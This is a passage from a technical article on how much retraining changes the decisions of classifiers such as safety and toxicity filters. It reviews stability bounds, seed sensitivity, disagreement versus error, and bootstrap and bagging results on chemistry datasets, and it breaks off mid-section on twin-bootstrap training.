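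Training is more stable in practice than the worst-case bounds suggest. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets differing in one example, using three image datasets and a small language modelling task. The distance between the two networks' weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and the researchers call their own bounds pessimistic. On ImageNet, the weights diverged much less when the substituted example came at the end of each pass instead of the beginning. However, these experiments tracked weights and error rates and did not measure how many decisions changed.

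Later bounds use more information about the problem. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replace the worst-case curvature with the expected curvature around the starting weights, and suggest using it to screen starting points. This could suit fine-tuned filters, whose starting weights come mostly from the base model. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) extends stability to sets of weights that training produces, but for $T$ steps of projected stochastic gradient descent on $n$ examples, its stability constant is of order $T^2/n$ in the worst case. Ignoring constant factors, with 100,000 examples that is informative only for the first 316 steps.

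*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) uses uniform stability to prove generalization bounds for deep networks. The bounds apply to stochastic Gauss-Newton, which uses curvature estimates to adjust each training step, so they don't cover filters trained by ordinary gradient descent.

### Random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, raised a more basic objection to uniform stability. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, with random ones and trained networks in the usual way. An Inception network learned 100% of the random training labels and scored 9.78% on the test set, which is about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75%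 on the test set. Changing only the labels therefore raised the gap between training and test error from 14 points to 90. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

Uniform stability takes the worst case over all training sets, including those with random labels, so its constant is the same in both CIFAR-10 experiments. Hardt and colleagues proved that the expected gap can't exceed this constant. Because the gap with random labels is about 90 points, the constant for this network and training method must be about 0.9 or more, which is too loose a bound to explain the 14-point gap with true labels. By the same reasoning, the constant for a two-class safety filter is at least 0.5 if the network can memorise random labels.

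Hardt and Recht wrote both papers with others, so the objection came partly from the people who had proved the bounds. Their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), repeats the objection and adds that a weaker, data-dependent notion of stability might still work.

Standard regularisation doesn't restore the guarantee either. A penalty on large weights makes a linear probe stable, but an Inception network trained with such a penalty and dropout still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels. There were exceptions, such as AlexNet, an older architecture that failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 once Zhang and colleagues added the penalty.

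The random-label argument rules out uniform stability as an explanation of why deep networks generalise, but it doesn't establish how stable their decisions are on new inputs, which is what matters for churn. A one-neighbour rule also memorises random labels perfectly, and its uniform stability constant is 1, but deleting one of its $n$ training examples changes at most $1/n$ of its decisions on average. Memorising an example's label makes the classifier's decision on that example sensitive to its deletion, but need not affect decisions on other inputs.

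Some later bounds depend on the labels. Zhou, Liang and Zhang (2018), in *Understanding Generalization Error of SGD in Nonconvex Optimization*, express stability in terms of the variance of the gradients during training, averaged over training sets, and use this to explain the effect of random labels in experiments. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, conclude that it remains unclear whether classical explanations based on limiting the class of possible models apply to practical neural networks. Even a complete explanation of generalisation would concern the generalisation gap, which can be small while churn is high.

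### The same seed, or all seeds

To measure how a change in the data affects a network, a developer can retrain it on the changed data with the same seed and count the decisions that differ. Alternatively, the developer can train many runs on each dataset and compare, for every input, the share of runs that flag it.

Hardt and colleagues define uniform stability in the second way, averaging the loss over seeds before comparing datasets. Their proof uses pairs of runs with the same seed because this makes the distance between the two runs' weights easy to track.

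Comparing training runs over all seeds can give the opposite result from comparing them with the same seed. For example, a training method could scramble the seed together with the training data and use the result to flag or pass each input at random. Over all seeds, every input has a 50% chance of being flagged whatever the dataset, so the method is perfectly stable by the first comparison. But if the developer changes one training example and keeps the seed, about half the decisions change.

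The formula that separated sampling from training also works here if we replace the sampling probability with the share of runs that flag an input. Suppose 30% of runs on the old data flag an input and 50% of runs on the new data do. Two runs with independent seeds, one from each dataset, then disagree 50% of the time. The seeds account for 46 of those percentage points and the change of data for 4. A guarantee about averages over seeds limits only the 4 points from the change of data.

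### Changing one weight by one bit

Fixing the seed would help if small changes to the data had small effects. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) fixed every source of randomness and then made the smallest possible change to one weight in a network's first layer. They changed its starting value by a single bit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

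In one pair of runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training both networks were about 90% accurate. Summers and Dinneen then repeated the experiment with many runs, changing a different random weight each time, and compared how much pairs of networks disagreed with how much they disagreed when all sources of randomness varied together.

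| Data and network | One-bit change | All random sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-6 | 19.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20.6% | 20.7% |
| Penn Treebank (text), recurrent network | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small network | 0.30% | 0.56% |

The one-bit change caused nearly as much disagreement as a new seed, except on MNIST, where the networks were over 99% accurate. But in linear models, a one-bit change altered no test predictions. Instability appeared as soon as Summers and Dinneen added one hidden layer, which fits the theory, because the hidden layer makes the training objective nonconvex.

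A replaced training example will usually change the weights by far more than one bit the first time training reaches it. If Summers and Dinneen's one-bit result carries over to changes in the data, replacing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would change about 10% of ResNet-14's decisions, even with the same seed. For a one-neighbour rule, the limit is 0.004%. Summers and Dinneen did not run this experiment, but it is hard to see why a replaced image would have less effect than a flipped bit.

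One possible reason is timing, since a replaced image has no effect until training reaches it. Kwok and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, changed the copy's weights, and then trained both networks on identical batches. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two diverge. The same small changes had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through. After half of training, only very large changes, of about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, made a noticeable difference.

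Summers and Dinneen had found almost the opposite. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and only then let them differ, accuracy varied nearly as much across runs as when they differed from the start. This only partly conflicts with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who made one change and then kept everything the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the random choices differ from that point until the end. Replacing a training example falls between the two, because the new example comes up again on every pass.

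The measures also differ. Kwok and colleagues mainly report the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A high barrier means that training ended in separate minima. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions. But Kwok and colleagues note that networks without a barrier can still differ on individual examples, so the absence of a barrier doesn't imply zero churn.

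Most current safety filters start from a pretrained model. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always improve stability. They fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and two million pretraining steps, and on two of the five tasks the most heavily pretrained version had the largest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems, longer pretraining could also make it less stable. The toxicity classifiers of Gomez and colleagues also started from pretrained weights, but pairs of runs disagreed on about 7 to 8% of texts.

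### Inconsistency and instability

Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, give the two sources of variation separate names. Inconsistency is the difference between runs on the same data. Instability is the difference between datasets after averaging over runs. Let $f_{S,r}(x)$ be the probabilities that a network trained on dataset $S$ with seed $r$ assigns to the classes, and let $\bar f_S(x)$ be their average over seeds. Then

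$$\text{inconsistency} = E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{S,r}(X)\,\|\,f_{S,r'}(X)\big)$$

$$\text{instability} = E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f_S(X)\,\|\,\bar f_{S'}(X)\big)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The datasets $S$ and $S'$ are independent samples, so instability measures the effect of replacing all the data. Neither quantity requires labels on the test inputs.

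Let $D$ be the sum of the two, and let $I$ be the mutual information between the trained weights and the training data, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the predicted probabilities, and as long as $I$ is not too large, Johnson and Zhang prove that

$$E[\text{generalisation gap}] \le 2\rho\sqrt{\frac{D\,I}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ depends on how steeply the loss can change.

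The bound contains a trade-off between inconsistency and $I$. More randomness in training tends to raise inconsistency, but it also lowers $I$ by making the weights less dependent on the particular training set. Fixing the seed removes inconsistency altogether but makes $I$ large and the bound loose, so a developer can't get a better guarantee from this theorem that way.

Nobody can realistically estimate $I$ for a deep network, so Johnson and Zhang tested whether $D$ alone rises and falls with the generalisation gap. For each training procedure, they trained networks on four separate training sets. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 sets had 4,000 images each, with eight runs per set, and the ImageNet sets had 120,000 images each, with four runs per set. Averaging over so few runs leaves some noise from the seeds, so the instability estimates are probably a little high.

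The link held when the last steps of training added little randomness, either because the step size shrank towards zero or because the final network used a running average of the weights. On CIFAR-10, it held across different architectures, batch sizes and training lengths. Inconsistency alone predicted the gap almost as well as the sum did, and measuring it doesn't require training on several datasets.

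With a constant step size and no averaging, $D$ tracked the gap only among procedures with the same step size. Larger steps made runs on the same data differ more, because the weights kept bouncing around a minimum until training stopped, but they hardly changed instability. Two procedures with the same gap could therefore have quite different values of $D$.

Johnson and Zhang next measured inconsistency in ten settings with mostly full-size datasets. In two of these, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, the base model of the toxicity classifiers above, on tasks about whether one text follows from or answers another. They used inconsistency to predict the gap of a network left out of the fit, on a scale where an error near 1 is very poor. The errors in the two RoBERTa settings were 0.15 and 0.18, compared with 0.58 and 0.98 for a competing measure, the sharpness of the training loss around the final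 weights. Each setting had only about 16 to 20 networks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but inconsistency predicted the gap better than sharpness did in all ten.

These results concern scores, and low inconsistency doesn't guarantee low churn. Near the threshold, a tiny divergence can reverse a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to different decisions although their divergence is only 0.0008, while scores of 0.98 and 0.80 lead to the same decision with a divergence of about 0.15. To measure churn, a developer can use the same design, with several datasets and several runs on each, but count how often decisions differ.

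## Disagreement between training runs compared with test error

Two training runs with the same error rate $e$ can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to a fraction $2e$ of them. In experiments with image networks, churn is often close to $e$, but the toxicity classifiers of Gomez and colleagues behave quite differently. If safety filters behaved like the image networks, a developer could estimate a filter's error rate by training it twice and measuring how often the two versions disagree on unlabelled traffic.

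### Churn in image networks and two ways to reduce it

Bhojanapalli and colleagues made an early measurement of churn caused only by randomness in training, and tested two remedies. The table lists the test error under standard training and the churn with and without the remedies.

| Dataset | Test error | Churn, standard training | Churn, minimum entropy | Churn, co-distillation | Churn, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
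| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 17.7% | 17.1% |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |

Under standard training, churn is nearly equal to test error on the two CIFAR datasets, slightly above it on SVHN, and well below it on ImageNet and iNaturalist. On ImageNet, a second run gave a different label to 5.9% of the images that the first run got right and to 44.8% of those the first run got wrong. The second run therefore gave the same wrong label for more than half of the first run's mistakes.

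On CIFAR-10, the initial weights affected churn more than the data order did. On a CPU, fixing only the data order left churn at 7.9%, about the same as when both varied, while fixing only the initial weights lowered it to 5.7%. The pattern was the same on a GPU. Other studies disagree about which matters more, so the ranking probably depends on the network and the training settings. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), for example, cites a study that found a larger effect from data order.

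The remedies follow from an inequality. A network's lead is the gap between the probabilities it assigns to its most likely class and the runner-up. Two networks can label an input differently only if the total distance between their predicted probabilities is larger than the smaller lead. Churn should therefore fall if the leads grow or the predictions move closer together.

Minimum entropy training increases the leads by penalising indecisive predictions. It replaces the usual training loss $L$ with

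$$(1-\alpha)\,L + \alpha\,\bar H$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the predictions, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Co-distillation instead trains two networks together and penalises differences between their predicted probabilities. The developer then deploys one of them. The churn figures in the table compare networks from separately trained pairs, so the improvement isn't just a matter of two partners copying each other.

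Minimum entropy alone barely reduced churn, but combining it with co-distillation cut churn by 22% to 46%. Accuracy also rose by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Co-distillation doubles the compute needed for training. Minimum entropy makes a network's confidence less reliable. On ImageNet, it raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 percentage points to 6.2, while co-distillation alone reduced the gap to 2.4.

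Training for longer doesn't seem to reduce the variation between runs. Summers and Dinneen varied training on CIFAR-10 from 50 to 2,000 passes through the data and found about the same amount of variation.

On CIFAR-100, the combined remedy lowered churn by 36% but error by only 12%. The closeness of churn to the error rate under standard training therefore does not hold for every training method.

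### When disagreement matches the error rate

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate random subsets of the same dataset. The two classifiers agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the correct labels. This held for deep networks, kernel methods and decision trees, including some with high error rates.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result without changing the data. They trained 100 image networks per condition on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

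| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Across the experiments, the test error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the rate of disagreement between runs that differed only in their random seed. Disagreement also tracked small differences in test error between networks with different widths, depths and batch sizes. All of these networks fitted their training data almost perfectly.

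Nakkiran and Bansal found that the runs' disagreement rate matched their test error only on average. On many individual images, the runs disagreed much more or much less often than they erred. This led them to reject the explanation that every run gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. If that were so, a guess would agree with the correct label exactly as often as with another run's guess, and the two rates would match on every image.

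### Why the two rates can be equal for a yes/no filter

Suppose a share $p$ of all possible training runs would flag a given input. Two independent runs then disagree about it with probability $2p(1-p)$.

The error rate also depends on how many such inputs are harmful. Take all the inputs that the same share $p$ of runs would flag, and let $h$ be the share of them that are harmful. A run errs by flagging a benign input or by passing a harmful one, so its error rate on this group is

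$$p(1-h) + (1-p)h$$

If $h = p$, the expected test error is also $2p(1-p)$. If $h = p$ in every group, disagreement equals test error across all traffic. This is the calibration condition that Jiang and colleagues use. For example, among inputs that 30% of runs flag, 30% must be harmful. The condition applies to the votes of many runs, not the score from a single run. They also prove the equality for more than two classes, under a weaker condition that averages over the classes.

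Subtracting the disagreement from the error rate shows what happens when calibration fails:

$$\text{error} - \text{disagreement} = (h-p)(1-2p)$$

| Share of runs that flag ($p$) | Share harmful ($h$) | Disagreement | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| 10% | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Error exceeds disagreement when the runs agree with each other more than their accuracy justifies. In the last row, every run passes every input in the group, so churn is zero, but a fifth of those inputs are harmful and every run misses them.

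When a classifier copies the label of the single nearest neighbour, the runs are calibrated, so churn equals error. When it takes a majority vote among several neighbours, the runs agree with each other more than the labels do, so churn falls below error. Nakkiran and Bansal likewise expect their conjectures to fail for majority-vote methods, and they don't expect them to apply directly to networks that don't fully fit the training data.

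### Kirsch and Gal's objection

Calibration may not hold on new traffic. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. It was also worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration therefore fails most on high-disagreement inputs and new data, where a developer would most like to rely on it.

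Checking the condition also requires labels from the traffic in question. Kirsch and Gal call the method circular because a developer who has those labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added the caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

The objection weakens the explanation more than the observation. In the same experiment, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off even as calibration got worse, and Kirsch and Gal accept that there is a regularity calibration doesn't explain. Jiang and colleagues had proved that the gap can't exceed their measure of calibration error, but this limit is loose. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the limit was between 4 and 10 percentage points, while the actual gaps were between 1 and 3.

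### Is variation between runs harmless?

Jordan argues that ordinary training produces networks of almost equal quality, whatever the seed. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After the longest training, average accuracy was 94.4%, and some pairs of seeds differed by more than one percentage point. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. A developer who retrains many times and keeps the best result would mostly be selecting for luck.

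Jordan estimated that accuracy over all possible test images had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points across seeds. Measured accuracy varied more because the test set was finite and each network's errors on different images were almost independent.

This is an argument about average accuracy, and churn can be high even if it is entirely correct. For a yes/no filter with independent errors in Jordan's sense, the standard deviation of measured accuracy across runs is

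$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{2n}}$$

where $C$ is the pairwise disagreement and $n$ the number of test inputs. With 7% disagreement, accuracy varies by about 0.19 points on 10,000 inputs and 0.02 points on a million. The runs disagree on 7% of inputs in both cases. The variation is harmless to a developer who cares only about the total number of errors, but the person whose post one seed removes and another leaves up is affected all the same.

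The formula fits the toxicity classifiers fairly well. The confidence intervals in Gomez and colleagues' paper suggest that their ToxiGen test set has about 800 texts. For a test set of that size and 6.8% disagreement, the formula predicts a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.65 points and a range of about 2.8 points across 40 runs. The observed range was 3.4 points, so most of the spread could be chance variation on the test set.

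Jordan found two exceptions in which some seeds really were better than others. The first was fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large. Over 1,000 runs, its true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT-Base. The second was unfamiliar inputs. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was about 0.26 points on sketches, compared with 0.03 on ordinary test images. Both could matter for safety filters, which developers often fine-tune from language models and which regularly receive unfamiliar inputs.

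### Toxicity classifiers disagree far less than they err

Two runs of the ToxiGen model disagreed on about one ToxiGen text in fifteen, well below the error rate of about one in six. The table compares the public reference model's error rate with the disagreement between retrained runs.

| Test data | Error of the reference model | Disagreement between runs | Share of a run's errors that another run repeats |
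| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxiGen | 16.6% | 6.8% | 80% |
| HateXplain | 32.2% | 8.4% | 87% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.9% | 8.7% | 88% |
| DynaHate | 41.9% | 8.4% | 90% |

The last column follows from the other two if the retrained runs err as often as the reference model. With two possible decisions, runs disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If both have error rate $e$ and are wrong together on a share $b$ of texts, then $C = 2(e-b)$, and so

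$$\frac{b}{e} = 1 - \frac{C}{2e}$$

If the disagreement rate between two runs equalled their error rate, they would share half of their mistakes. The ToxiGen models share 80% to 90% of theirs, and the same calculation gives 88% to 94% for the Jigsaw models. The retrained ToxiGen models did slightly better than the reference on ToxiGen, but even at the lowest error rate of any run, 13.2%, the disagreement rate is only about half the error rate.

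DynaHate shows that disagreement can be a very poor warning signal. The error rate is 2.5 times as high on DynaHate as on ToxiGen, but disagreement is only about a quarter higher. A developer who tracked disagreement on unlabelled posts would see a small change while the filter became barely better than one that passed everything. A filter that passed everything would have no churn, and its error rate would be about 44%, the share of DynaHate texts that are toxic.

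All 35 runs must share many of these errors. The runs gave conflicting decisions on 34.1% of DynaHate texts. Even if a typical run were wrong on all of those, its 41.9% error rate would have to include at least another 7.8% of texts, on which all 35 runs agree and are wrong. If a typical run is right on about half of the contested texts, all 35 runs are wrong on about 25% of the dataset.

### How runs come to share mistakes

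Changing the seed does not correct errors that come from the training data or the base model. Runs that differ only in the seed learn from the same examples, so if annotators marked harmless slang as toxic, every run learns to flag it. If the training set lacks some kind of abuse, every run is likely to miss it. Fine-tuned runs also start from the same base model, which may represent two quite different texts in almost the same way.

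Some shared mistakes may be errors in the test labels. When a label is wrong, every run that classifies the text correctly is marked wrong. Definitions of toxicity also differ between datasets, so a model trained on ToxiGen can apply its training labels consistently and still do poorly on DynaHate.

For each test image, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, compared squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the correct label, with variance, which measures how much individual networks differ from that average. For large networks, the two were about equal on correctly classified images. On misclassified images, squared bias was larger, so most of the error was common to the networks. For a yes/no filter, squared bias must exceed variance whenever the average score is on the wrong side of 0.5. The number of such inputs still has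 to be measured, which requires labels.

### Fine-tuned language models

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) ran the closest recent test of individual decisions in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on standard language tasks and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows five tasks with two possible answers, along with shared-error figures calculated from their results.

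| Task | Error | Disagreement | Both runs wrong | Standard deviation of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.5% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 0.2 points |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 15.0% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 0.2 points |
| WiC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 31.6% | 20.9% | 21.1% | 2.8 points |
| MultiRC (is a proposed answer correct?) | 21.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% | 12.2 points |
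| COPA (which cause or effect is more likely?) | 26.8% | 32.4% | 10.6% | 12.8 points |

When accuracy was steady across runs, disagreement was well below error. On BoolQ, runs shared 83% of their mistakes, which is close to the toxicity results. On MultiRC and COPA, disagreement exceeded error, but accuracy varied so much that some runs probably failed outright. A developer would discard those runs, and the remaining ones would probably disagree less.

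Whether disagreement between runs tracks test error can depend on what the random seed changes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied lightly fine-tuned models, including the language models GPT-2 and OPT, on familiar and unfamiliar data. When runs differed only in data order or data subset, they kept agreeing on unfamiliar inputs even as accuracy fell. Agreement fell along with accuracy only when the runs started with different random weights in the final layer.

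Varying both the final layer and the data order between training runs doesn't always make disagreement match test error. In the toxicity experiments, the seed changed both, yet disagreement hardly rose on DynaHate. The results for image networks are less clear-cut, since Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement between pretrained networks was often close to their test error on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

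The runs probably agree partly because they share a base model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models from 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds, using ten fine-tuning seeds for each. The pretraining seed explained about 74% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. This result is about overall performance, but it fits Chang and colleagues' finding that refusals on individual prompts differ much more after a new pretraining seed than after a new post-training seed.

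No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared disagreement with error for a current guard model. Until one does, the toxicity and BoolQ results are the better guide for fine-tuned filters. They suggest that two runs from the same base model can agree on a decision mainly because both inherited the same mistake.

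## Retraining on a different sample of the data

Gomez and colleagues trained every run of a classifier on the same examples, so the runs could share any mistake those examples caused. Retraining on a new sample from the same population changes the examples too. Developers can rarely measure the resulting cross-sample churn directly, because they would need at least two separate full-size labelled datasets.

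### Estimating churn from one dataset

The bootstrap treats the one available training set as if it were the whole population. To make a bootstrap sample from a training set of $N$ examples, the developer draws $N$ at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The developer trains a classifier on each of several bootstrap samples and runs all the classifiers on the same test set, which contains none of the training examples. The pairwise disagreement among the classifiers is the estimate of cross-sample churn.

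A bootstrap sample is made by drawing $N$ times with replacement from the $N$ original examples. It misses a given example with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37%, so it contains about 63% of the original examples. Two bootstrap samples share about 40% of the original examples, whereas two new samples from a large population would share almost none.

The bootstrap estimate should be good for a regularised linear probe with a large training set, because the probe's scores change gradually with the data. For other methods it can be far too low. If a tenth of similar inputs are harmful, two filters that each copy the label of the nearest training example disagree 18% of the time when their training data are independent. With two bootstrap samples of one dataset, the nearest example is the same 46% of the time, so the estimate would be only 9.7%. Prastalo and Jablonka justify the bootstrap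 by noting that the dataset approaches the population as it grows, but the estimate for this filter would stay too low however large the dataset.

A useful check is to split the training set in half, train a classifier on each half, and compare the inputs they flag. The halves are independent samples, but classifiers trained on half the data will probably churn more than those trained on all of it.

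Safety datasets often contain many near-copies of the same attack. A bootstrap sample that misses one copy will usually contain another, which makes the estimate of churn too low. Sampling whole groups of related prompts instead of single prompts avoids this. But resampling can't add an attack that the dataset lacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring model uncertainty, makes the general point that bootstrap estimates can only reflect what is in the original dataset.

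The random seed usually changes between bootstrap runs too, so the estimate includes churn from both the seed and the sample. Developers can separate the two by training with several seeds on each sample, as Johnson and Zhang did.

### Nine chemistry datasets

Prastalo and Jablonka used the bootstrap on chemistry datasets of 304 to 4,658 training examples. Each classifier is a small network with two hidden layers, trained from scratch to predict whether a molecule or material has some property, such as causing mutations. For most datasets, the input is a list of 2,048 bits recording which chemical fragments a molecule contains. They trained ten networks per dataset, each on its own bootstrap sample and with its own initial weights.

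| Dataset | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy gap between two runs | Churn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DILI (liver injury) | 304 | 72.4% | 4.1 points | 16.8% |
| CYP2D6 (breakdown by an enzyme) | 427 | 75.2% | 4.2 points | 13.3% |
| Pgp (blocking a transport protein) | 780 | 84.2% | 2.0 points | 10.3% |
| BACE (blocking an enzyme) | 968 | 77.9% | 1.8 points | 16.1% |
| TADF (light-emitting molecules) | 1,007 | 80.6% | 1.3 points | 12.7% |
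| MOF-thermal (heat stability) | 1,251 | 71.8% | 1.5 points | 21.8% |
| BBB-Martins (entering the brain) | 1,300 | 86.7% | 1.7 points | 8.0% |
| BBBP (entering the brain) | 1,305 | 83.8% | 1.5 points | 8.5% |
| AMES (causing mutations) | 4,658 | 77.9% | 1.6 points | 15.2% |

Between two retrainings of the chemistry networks, accuracy changed by 1.3 to 4.2 points, while 8.0% to 21.8% of decisions changed. If the runs on each dataset have about the same error rate, two runs shared between 61% and 74% of their mistakes. The ToxiGen models, which differed only in their seeds, shared 80% to 90%. The chemistry networks may have shared fewer mistakes partly because their training data changed, but they also have no pretrained base model in common.

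In three imbalanced datasets, CYP2D6 and the two about entering the brain, churn was two to four times as high in the rarer class. In BBB-Martins, churn was 18.0% for the 22% of molecules that don't enter the brain and 5.2% for the rest. The rarer class is the negative one in both brain datasets and the positive one in CYP2D6, so the instability seems to depend on how rare a class is rather than whether it is positive or negative.

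Safety filters deal with much rarer classes than the datasets Prastalo and Jablonka studied. They kept only datasets on which the network was at least five percentage points more accurate than always choosing the more common class. This excluded ClinTox, in which 93% of test molecules belong to one class. No safety filter could meet the condition on traffic with 1% harmful inputs, because a filter that passes everything is already 99% accurate.

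More training data helped only a little. When Prastalo and Jablonka varied the size of the BACE training set, churn was 18% to 20% with 200 to 400 examples and 15% to 17% with 500 to 968. The divergence between two networks' predicted probabilities fell by about 13% for each doubling of the data. The curve seemed to them to level off at around 800 examples, but it depended on how they had split the data, and it is weak evidence about a filter trained on 100,000 prompts. In simulations by Miller and Blume, going from 500 to 5,000 examples made every model's predictions steadier but did not eliminate the variation.

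### Averaging over seeds or over samples

Prastalo and Jablonka first tried three common techniques that average over randomness in training while keeping the data the same. Their deep ensemble averages the predictions of five networks trained with different seeds. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 20 times with different random units switched off and averages the results. Stochastic weight averaging takes snapshots of one network's weights during the second half of training and averages them. None of the three consistently reduced churn, which changed by between −22% and +13% depending on the technique and dataset.

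This fits the argument in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) that deep ensembles reduce variation from the training procedure but not from the data. It also suggests that seeds contributed little to churn on most of these datasets, since averaging over five seeds would otherwise have reduced it noticeably. The exception is MOF-thermal, where churn fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

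Bagging instead averages over models trained on different bootstrap samples. With five models, it cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. The table shows the results for one division into training and test data, along with those for twin-bootstrap, Prastalo and Jablonka's own method. Across all three divisions they tried, bagging with five models cut churn by 35% to 62%.

| Dataset | One network | Deep ensemble of 5 | Bagging, 2 models | Bagging, 5 models | Twin-bootstrap |
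| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DILI | 16.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| CYP2D6 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Pgp | 10.3% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| BACE | 16.1% | 15.8% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| TADF | 12.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| MOF-thermal | 21.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| BBB-Martins | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| BBBP | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
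| AMES | 15.2% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

These figures probably overstate how much bagging would help when a developer retrains on new data. Each single network and each deep ensemble was trained on one bootstrap sample of the training set, while each bagged ensemble of five was trained on five samples, which together contain about 99% of the set. Any two bagged ensembles were therefore trained on nearly the same examples.

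Prastalo and Jablonka also tested bagging on three datasets with numerical predictions, where it reduced the average difference between retrainings by 29% to 32% with two models and 55% to 58% with five. Averaging $K$ independent draws reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or 29% for two draws and 55% for five. Because the measured reductions are so close to these values, most of the benefit may come from drawing repeatedly from one dataset.

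If a filter gave every input the same score, equal to the share of harmful labels in its training set, bagging five models would reduce the variation in that score by 55% in this experimental design. Bagging wouldn't reduce the variation at all if the developer collected a new dataset, because the average over bootstrap samples would be roughly the share in that dataset. Networks respond to data in more complicated ways, and bagging probably does make them somewhat steadier. A fair test would bag within each of two separate datasets and compare the results.

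Bagging can also cause a filter to miss rare attacks. If the training set contains a single example of an attack, each model has a 37% chance of being trained without it. The average score could then fall below the threshold even if every model trained on the example flags the attack.

### Twin-bootstrap training

Twin-bootstrap trains two networks together and adds a penalty when their predictions differ. The co-distillation method that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested has the same kind of penalty, but there both networks learn from the same data. In twin-bootstrap, networks $A$ and $B$ learn from separate bootstrap samples $S_A$ and $S_B$, and the loss is

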